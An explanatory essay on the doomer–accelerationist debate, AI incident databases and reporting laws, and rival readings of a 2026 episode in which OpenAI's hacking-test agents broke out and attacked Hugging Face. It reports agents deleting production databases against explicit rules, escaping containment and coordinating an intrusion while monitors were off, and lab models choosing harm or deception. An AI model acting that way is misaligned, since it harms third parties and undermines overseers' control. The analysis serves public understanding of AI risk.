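# Doomers, accelerationists and AI accidents: whether harm done by AI is a reason to stop

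## Who are the doomers and the accelerationists, and what do they disagree about?

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" are informal names for opposing sides in the argument over how fast to develop artificial intelligence. A doomer thinks advanced AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe that developers should stop building it or slow down sharply. An accelerationist thinks they should build it as fast as possible, because delay would do more harm than it prevents. Both sides cite AI incidents, events where the development or use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Many of these are ordinary failures that do limited damage, and people can recover from them. A catastrophe here means harm so large that society could not recover and learn from it, up to human extinction. Much of the disagreement is about whether we can learn anything about catastrophes from ordinary failures.

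Recent court and company records show how ordinary such a failure can be. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the data and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

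Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, drew two lessons with different implications after an AI agent deleted the company's data. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane mostly blames the systems around the model. Railway let a single command wipe a storage volume without confirmation and kept the backups on that same volume, and the agent held access tokens with broad permissions. Engineers can change all of this. But Futurism also quotes Crane responding to the objection that PocketOS should have bought a better model. The company was using the best one on sale, with explicit safety rules, "and it deleted our production data anyway."

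The other example comes from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months containing 15 court cases invented by an AI tool and eight fabricated quotations. The lawyers had never checked the citations in an ordinary legal database. Judges have mostly treated such filings as misconduct by lawyers. The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla of New York ended a case in February 2026 over repeated false citations, but said she does not oppose using AI for research and writing.

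Other people hear news of this kind and conclude that work on AI should end. Early in 2026, journalists were covering security holes in AI agents and nonconsensual sexual images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by the software commentator who writes as Internet of Bugs, describes several interviews prompted by those stories. In them, the head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, moved the conversation to stopping AI "before it kills us all." Although this account comes from an opponent, the step it describes, from a present fault to a demand to stop, is the one that needs examining.

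### Where the labels came from

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. Popik, a word historian, found it used in February 2005 on a message board about oil depletion, as a name for people who expected shortages to cause a recession or depression. By 2018 it was also the name of an internet cartoon of a despairing man in his twenties. In the AI debate, the word therefore suggests a temperament as much as a belief, and opponents often use it as an insult.

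The word "doomer" is also vague. *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can, many of whom work on AI risk), reports that its writer had assumed a doomer puts the probability of disaster above 80 percent or so, but a quick poll at a party turned up other definitions. Nor does a person's estimate of the risk determine which policy they support. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and want a worldwide ban, while someone else puts it at 90 percent and thinks a ban hopeless. Some writers in the same circles still use the word because there is no agreed replacement.

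"Accelerationism" began as philosophy. In the 1970s Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated about pushing the forces inside capitalism further instead of resisting them, and the British philosopher Nick Land later built a darker theory on the idea. The AI version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* says it was introduced in a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a play on effective altruism (EA), and the movement grew up as a reply to it. In diyhpl.us' transcript *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over that.

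Unlike "doomer", "e/acc" is a label people chose for themselves. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put it in their public profiles. Supporters call their opponents doomers or "decels", short for decelerationists, and apply the terms loosely. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* says its writer likes technology but expects to be called a decel just for criticising Andreessen.

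### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the most uncompromising version of the doomer case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, an AI better than any human at every intellectual task.

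They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because developers run an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, instead of writing the behaviour line by line. Training checks outward behaviour, and many different inner drives could produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, only for humans to invent sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence, they argue, would likewise end up wanting something its makers did not choose. It would have uses for the resources people live on, and it would be better than people at getting them.

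Engineers normally learn from accidents, so when a bridge falls, the next one is better. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method won't work for superintelligence, because any safety technique has to work the first time anyone relies on it against a system able to kill everybody, and trials on weaker systems cannot reproduce that condition. They therefore ask for a worldwide ban, with international monitoring of the chips that training requires.

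Internet of Bugs objects that many things are grown and unpredictable without being deadly. Nobody can fully predict traffic, or knows which part of which index produced a given search result, and neither threatens humanity. The objection is fair in that "it will kill us" does not follow from "we do not understand it". It weakens the doomers' argument as a whole less, because traffic does not form plans or evade the people managing it. That argument depends mainly on the claim that a sufficiently capable AI would competently pursue aims of its own.

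The pause campaigns have often asked for less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. PauseAI, a protest group founded that year, wants governments to agree on a pause that lasts until developers know how to build such systems safely. Someone can support either proposal because they think the risk is serious and the extra time would be useful, without believing that everyone will otherwise die.

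### The case for speed

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and later the investment firm a16z, published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In its passage on AI, reprinted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*, he names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI can fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a withheld AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) highlights his related claim that markets are the best way to drive technology, in a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end.

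The word "murder" is rhetoric, but delay does have victims, and they are harder to see than the victims of an accident. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion alive. Suppose, far too generously, that AI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. It would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75 percent of 8 billion is 60 million. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

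So the lives AI could save are not enough to win the argument against someone who thinks a year of extra safety work would cut the risk by a full percentage point. An accelerationist also has to believe that the risk is tiny or that delay would not reduce it. Many do. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor says most supporters see banning AI as like banning penicillin, because they think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the lives saved would far outnumber the expected deaths.

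Verdon's own argument is stranger and does not depend on counting lives. Writing as Beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, Verdon starts from thermodynamics. He argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that people should therefore help them grow. He then makes a more familiar argument against central control, which is that regulators have only crude models of a system too complex to predict, and suppress variety when they try to control it. He cites a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, on which a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness within it. Verdon concludes that less variety means slower adaptation, so it is best to let the market find uses for a new technology.

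A reader's comment beneath the notes compares the appeal to the "will of the universe" to a doctor refusing to treat a cancer patient because the ecosystem needs the nitrogen. We have no reason to want something just because the universe tends towards it. The argument about variety is better, and it doesn't depend on the physics. But selection works by discarding failures, so it needs survivors. The argument suits accidents like deleted databases, where other firms can learn from one firm's loss. It doesn't apply to an accident that kills everyone, which is the only kind Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about. Verdon also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the replacement of humans by machine minds would not obviously count as a failure. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's appeal to saving human lives.

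### Two positions outside the pair

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the way both camps frame the debate in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures, and that its effects will arrive over decades because firms, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. In a later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

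Their view of accidents is close to an engineer's. They hold that those who build and deploy a system have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, that market forces often give them the incentive, and that regulation should fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has prospered while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, lost its licence and then went out of business. For larger dangers, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors. Their analysis excludes military AI, which is a considerable exception.

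*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may well come gradually at first, but rejects the central inference that AI will therefore go on behaving like earlier technologies. The objection is good as far as it goes. We can use slow adoption to estimate how soon a tool will change the economy, but it is a much weaker guide to what a very capable system might do before most firms have adopted it.

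The other outside position is that talk of doom distracts from present harms. Internet of Bugs lists psychotic episodes linked to chatbots, disinformation, fake sexual images, faulty facial recognition and invented court cases, and wants society to deal with these first. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the related charge that the threat of extinction serves to justify expensive or harmful projects.

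Internet of Bugs takes the charge further. It argues that no government could enforce or even verify a worldwide ban, so anyone frightened of superintelligence will conclude that the right people must build it first, and the public's fear will end up giving AI companies permission to race. Some companies and politicians do talk this way, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the doomers' own premises. Racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it can. The claim about distraction is harder to judge, because it rests on a handful of interviews in which nobody shows that a legislator or a newspaper would otherwise have spent the time on deepfakes.

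### Why two camps no longer describe the field

Some of the people who voice fear of AI are also building it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By 2026, some of them were also asking for AI development to slow down. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has repeatedly urged a global pause, that Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed a slowdown, and that senior researchers at the leading laboratories signed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thompson adds that most of them then went back to work on more powerful systems.

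Researchers who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether to help build it. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", but stayed at the company. Hubinger fits neither label, sharing the doomers' estimate of the danger while helping to build the technology. Each label combines a belief about risk, a view about policy and a choice of job, but people now hold these in most of the possible combinations.

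"Stopping" can also mean different things. A halt ends development, a pause stops it for a time, and pacing deliberately slows it down. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to work on superintelligence, the 2023 letter called for a pause, and the 2026 letter, as its title suggests, is about pace. An incident that falls far short of justifying a halt might still justify a slower pace.

It also matters whether the aim is to stop development (building a system), deployment (making it available) or use (applying it to a task). In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine responded to a lawyer's false citations by sending the lawyer on a course and ordering "clear procedures" at the firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports. That order restricts one firm's use of AI, not development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most benefits and risks to come from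 deployment, so they prefer rules about use. Yudkowsky and Soares think the fatal event could happen as soon as the system exists, perhaps inside the laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gives the worry about laboratories some support because the trouble began in a developer's own test.

### From an accident to a demand to stop

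People who argue from an accident to a ban seldom spell out the steps. Put in full, the argument runs:

1. Something went wrong.
2. It went wrong for a reason that will persist.
3. With stronger systems, the same reason will cause a catastrophe.
4. Stopping is therefore better than repairing.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all four statements, but their argument for the last one does not depend on accidents. It rests on how training works, and it would be just as strong or weak if no AI agent had ever deleted anything, so they use incidents only as illustrations. People without a prior theory of superintelligence have to start from the first statement and work up to the last.

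People rarely dispute that something went wrong when a database is lost, but they disagree more about laboratory tests. Developers and researchers have placed models in artificial conflicts where one option harms a person, and the models have often chosen that option. Internet of Bugs accepts the results but says that headlines about attempted blackmail or murder misdescribe them.

Some causes of these accidents are more likely to persist than others. Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent from another company, Replit, wiped a live database during a freeze that was meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. That two different products failed in much the same way suggests that these agents do not reliably follow written instructions. In both cases the surrounding software also let the destructive command through,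 a flaw that is easy to fix. Verdon would leave the fixing to competition. Narayanan and Kapoor would have engineers give each system the fewest permissions it needs and make its actions reversible. They do not claim that every fault inside the model will go away. They think that training models to refuse harmful requests is inherently brittle, so they put the main defences against misuse elsewhere.

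Most critics accept that faults in AI may persist but doubt that they would lead to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that we do not yet know whether the true risk is above zero. Their argument holds only if bad systems behave badly while the stakes are low. Owners would not catch a system that behaved well in tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat the engineers. Internet of Bugs doubts catastrophe for another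 reason. Early in 2026 it found "literally zero evidence" that AI could improve itself without human direction. That claim has dated quickly. By September Hubinger was writing that self-improvement was coming faster than Anthropic had thought.

A person can also accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose stopping it. Andreessen's argument about lost lives supports this position, as do doubts about whether a ban could be enforced. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that when a policy of restricting it to a few groups fails, it fails all at once. In their 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they add that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm already done. A doomer will answer that extinction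 is the one harm we can't wait to see before acting. Some opponents of a ban go further and say it is impossible, because societies never give up a transformative technology.

The heads of the AI companies are harder to classify. They say that the danger is real and that a general slowdown would be good, which is nearly the whole argument, but they have not stopped on their own. Thompson describes them as captive to the belief that they have no choice, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on may think that its own withdrawal would change little. The fourth statement therefore covers two proposals, that everyone should stop together and that each developer should stop whatever the others do. The reasons for stopping together do not automatically support stopping alone.

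## What do counts of AI incidents show?

People who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous often look at incident totals, because a single accident may be a fluke. One widely quoted total comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. To judge whether this rise is a reason to slow down, we have to know what the archive's editors count and how much more people were using AI.

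### What counts as an incident

Anyone can send the AIID a news story, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides what to do with it. The current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. To judge whether the AI's part was important, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editors do not investigate the allegations, so some entries record only what a public source has alleged.

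An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot starts moving dangerously, it is a near miss when a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. Editors also normally leave out errors that never get beyond a test or a private draft. A court case invented by an AI therefore counts once a lawyer has cited it in a filing, but a laboratory experiment in which a model chooses to harm someone normally doesn't.

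The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has an entry on the PocketOS deletion, uses software instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of stories about AI, and OpenAI's language models sort them. An event is an "incident" if it caused actual harm, for example to someone's health, rights or property, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to such harm.

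The models can badly misclassify events. In December 2025 a small aircraft lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's automatic landing system brought it down safely. The monitor's entry, the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), classes this as an AI incident on the grounds that the definition covers harm "or its prevention", but the OECD's definition does not contain those words. The models also labelled news stories about the landing inconsistently, most as incidents but others as a hazard or as background information. By July 2026 the OECD monitor was also using a "Beneficial Use" label, which should cover such cases.

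A third record, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is broader than the AIID because it includes controversies as well as incidents. In May 2024 it held 905 entries, compared with the AIID's 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Like the AIID, it takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. One entry concerns Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures, and another, journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Whether these count as incidents depends on the definition, and as of July 2025 there was no agreed one, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

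The rules on duplicates affect the count almost as much. The AIID keeps one record per event, and editors attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' notices to it. They can file a separate but very similar event as a "variant" of an existing incident. They don't open a record for every image or message in a campaign, so one record can cover a great deal of harm. Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour at its peak, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). A simple count can give an episode like that the same weight as one bad legal brief.

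The OECD's software, by contrast, may count a scandal more than once if it stays in the news. The software compares each new event with existing ones, but it adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events.

### How many, and of what kind

The figures for earlier years are reliable. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the AI Index's count for 2023 as 149. The count therefore rose about 56 percent to 233 in 2024, almost the same percentage as the following year. None of these numbers is final, because editors keep adding old events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) carries a warning that totals for past years change. That may be why the news site Cybernews, using the same database, counted 346 incidents for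 2025 instead of 362.

The figures for 2026 are partial. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AIID added 148 records from May to July. It had added 101 from August to October 2025, 108 in the following three months and, judging by the record numbers, 109 from February to April. The pace has picked up, but these dates show when editors opened the records, which can be long after the events. Part of the increase could come from editors working through a backlog.

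The OECD's numbers are much larger. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over six months. By mid-September the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One of the newest was a study in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand, a kind of test result that AIID editors would normally reject.

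About half of the AIID's entries from 2025 involve deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Cybernews counted 179 among that year's 346 cases, according to TechRound, and found that misuse involving trust and deception was more common than technical faults or accidents. Vehicles make up a smaller share, at least in older data. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that the automotive sector accounted for 9.5 percent of AIAAIC's entries, and that Tesla was the company whose use of AI appeared most often in the AIID, with 39 incidents.

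Chatbots and autonomous agents are harder to separate. An AIID editor can tag the same event as both, but should use the agent tag only where there is evidence that the system took several consequential steps through tools or other software, so the label depends on how much a journalist found out. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's stories into 14 themes, but it tracks each theme's share of media coverage, not its share of harm.

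In the argument between doomers and accelerationists, an incident's cause matters more than the product involved. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with AI, from failure, where the system does harm that nobody wanted. Their third category is security, where an attacker exploits the system itself, and the three can overlap. A deepfake scam is misuse, and it works because the software does what the scammer asks. It may be a good reason for rules about fraud or for restricting certain tools, but it is weak evidence that AI systems will pursue aims of their own. The deletion of PocketOS's database is at least relevant to that question. If most incidents involve deepfakes, the total can rise or stay flat regardless of whether the faults that worry Yudkowsky and Soares are getting worse.

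### The missing denominator

A count also rises when people use a technology more. Recorded AI incidents rose by 55 percent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If use of AI doubled over the same period, there were 22 percent fewer incidents per use. AI became safer per use if use grew by more than 55 percent and more dangerous if it grew by less, provided that the records are equally complete in both years.

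Nobody has a good measure of how much use grew. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88 percent of organisations have adopted AI and that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years. These figures count users but don't measure how much each one uses AI. Someone who asked a chatbot one question a week in 2024 and had an agent editing code all day in 2025 counts as one user in both years.

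A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to measuring a rate. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both years, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. That could mean that the problem is getting worse at a minority of firms, or that the firms already having incidents expanded their use of AI fastest.

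Deaths in air travel per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database site. The passenger mile is a sensible denominator because one passenger mile is much like another. AI has no equivalent, and a single rate for all of it would average things that have little to do with each other. Miles work for robotaxis, whose operators can publish crash rates, but invented citations would need to be measured against the number of court filings written with AI, and voice-cloning fraud perhaps against the number of people scammers called.

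Even if we could measure the rate of incidents per use perfectly, the two camps could still disagree about what it meant. If the rate really fell by 22 percent, an accelerationist could fairly say the technology was getting safer as people learned to use it. A doomer could reply that what matters to the world is the total number of incidents, which still rose by 55 percent. The reply is stronger if some uses carry a small chance of catastrophe, because doubling the number of uses while cutting the risk of each by 22 percent still leaves the overall risk about 55 percent higher. But we can't learn from the count whether any use carries such a chance, and whether small failures are evidence of one is a separate question.

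### What never reaches the records

The 22 percent figure also assumes that the same share of incidents reached the database in both years. The number of recorded incidents is the number of uses, multiplied by the incidents per use, multiplied by the share of incidents that someone records. If use doubled but the recorded share halved, because journalists lost interest in routine failures, then incidents per use rose by 55 percent. If use and the recorded share both doubled, because AI had become a bigger story, then incidents per use fell by 61 percent. The published totals are consistent with either result, as well as with the 22 percent figure.

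The recorded share is probably low, because reporting to the AIID and AIAAIC is voluntary and brings no reward, as Agarwal and Nene point out, and a company that reports its own failure may lose customers. Williams and Scurrell call the totals "severe underestimates" for this reason. The AIID has had little success getting companies to explain what went wrong. Of the 962 incidents that Richards, Benn and Zilka studied in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only 48 had a formal response on file. Some companies may have answered elsewhere, so this doesn't prove concealment, but it does mean that the archive depends on outsiders noticing failures.

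Outsiders may detect an incident without knowing that AI caused it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the website's staff detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If OpenAI had not looked, or had not told anyone, the intrusion might have been recorded as an ordinary hack.

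The records also reflect the interests and working hours of a few people. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, and that one of them, Atherton, who co-wrote the editorial guide, had submitted 23 percent. The Guardian was the most common source. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the records probably overrepresent rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and they tell researchers not to present the counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure.

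The OECD has tried comparing AI incidents with total news coverage of AI. According to its monitor's site, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This doesn't necessarily support accelerationists. Newspapers don't cover AI in proportion to how much people use it, so the share could have fallen because of a surge in stories about investment and new products.

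### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting would reduce the dependence on newspapers. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that reports would be first-hand and someone could check them. No such repository exists, but some narrower reporting requirements do.

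Since 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to report "serious incidents", such as serious harm to someone's health. The Act also provides for reports on high-risk systems, starting later. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

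These laws will not cover most of the incidents in the databases. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 uses thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The PocketOS deletion fell far below both. They also object that the European and Californian rules mostly require reports only after harm has happened. A developer might see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what the person did next. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. SB 53 has one trigger that does not require harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This is close to what doomers fear most, so California may collect some evidence on it before anyone is hurt.

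Severity grades would help too, because a total that counts a fatal crash the same as a corrected court filing is hard to use. But grading is difficult. Agarwal and Nene found that entries in the AIID and AIAAIC often contain too little detail to judge how bad an incident was. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. But neither the mass production of sexual deepfakes nor psychological harm from chatbots reached "severe" in any single category, though regulators clearly treated both as serious. The criteria captured both only when the researchers assessed many small harms together.

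Some harms can't be counted as separate incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from this how many of them the chatbot made worse, and some would have been ill anyway. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such figures as banks treat fraud losses, by agreeing on a normal level and requiring action when the rate moves away from it. OpenAI can calculate that rate because it knows how many people use its product, a number the public databases lack.

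## How was one AI accident read in opposite ways?

An incident database counts the break-in at Hugging Face as one incident, but people who accepted most of the same facts about it reached opposite conclusions. Some thought AI development had to slow down, and others thought most people had little to worry about. Each had a reading of the event, meaning an interpretation of which fact matters and what follows from it.

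In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and two days later the company admitted that the agents were its own.

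### A warning shot

In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the intrusion the clearest warning shot so far. A warning shot is an incident that does limited damage but that people take to show that a much larger danger of the same kind is real. Häggström emphasizes that AI agents acted in the real world beyond what their users intended, and did it well enough to break into another company. As far as anyone knows, such agents have not yet hacked hospitals, banks or nuclear weapons, and he asks how long that will last.

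In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks the event is serious, though he starts with facts that make it look milder. The agents were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking. OpenAI had turned off some of their guardrails, some experts suspected it had botched the test environment, and AI systems had been cheating on tests for years. His reason for thinking the event serious is that it fits an argument people worried about AI had made beforehand. A model trained only to predict text mostly imitates people, and may well imitate nice ones. But companies want agents that finish long tasks, so they also train models on whether they succeed. That training strengthens whatever leads to success, including actions the developer never thought to forbid.

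Alexander wants the companies to slow down together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he estimates that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 percent, because its staff and funding would go elsewhere. He would rather each company publicly support a joint slowdown and lobby for one.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and was one of three outside investigators who examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. She told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, "This might be the clearest ..." She worries that later agents could hide their actions better, so that people would learn of the problem too late.

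People who call the event a warning shot disagree about how to respond. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI used it to renew a call for an international ban. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the intrusion as a "warning shot" for the company and the world, but it proposes better monitoring, stricter isolation of tests and more training against this kind of behaviour, with slower development "when needed".

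Some people who take AI risk seriously thought other worried people were claiming more than the event showed. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned against this, and the blogger readsfast (2026) similarly complained in July that commentators were fitting the event to their existing claims about an AI takeover. According to the blogger, OpenAI had switched off safeguards and organised the work irresponsibly, and each agent's actions could look reasonable in isolation. The complaint is fair against anyone who cites the intrusion as proof that AI systems secretly plan to take power, because nobody has published evidence that these agents hid a long-term aim from OpenAI during their training, which safety researchers call scheming. It has less force against Alexander, whose argument depends only on an agent pursuing a good score too hard.

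### A careless company

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the fault lay with OpenAI. A language model only produces text, and a separate program, called a harness, turns that text into actions. Newport thinks the model produced a quirky but rational plan, as language models often do, and the harness carried it out. A system built for a hacking test is supposed to break into servers, so he sees no rogue agent and no surprising new ability. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic and had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Newport writes that people who work in cybersecurity should prepare for a new arms race, but that for everyone else "there's not much to personally worry about here."

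Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, is harsher. In an interview published by the institute, she says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She says talk of autonomous models is convenient for the company, which can use it both to escape responsibility and to advertise its product.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) bases policy recommendations on this reading. After the intrusion, two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, while the problem she sees is a company that disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm, with nobody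 overseeing the test and no clear rule about who was liable. She notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what companies do with models internally. She therefore recommends mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to third parties. People who don't believe that AI is about to go rogue can still support these measures if they believe that AI companies cut corners as other companies do.

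Klonick's claim that "someone left the door open" is too simple. OpenAI says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software. Still, a company that runs powerful hacking agents should expect them to find unknown flaws, and OpenAI was relying heavily on one barrier while its monitors were off. The accident can still be read as carelessness if OpenAI skipped a precaution that a competent company would have taken.

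### A publicity stunt

Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor at KTH, suggested to the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the affair might just have been a stunt to show how capable OpenAI's models are. Häggström reports her remark and says an academic computer scientist then wrote to him to defend the idea. The developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asks in its title whether this was the first known runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called a later report about the models "basically a marketing pitch". They are suspicious because OpenAI was admitting to an ability that it also sells and needs investors to believe in. People who hold this view seldom propose a policy, but the view implies that governments should disregard the company's account.

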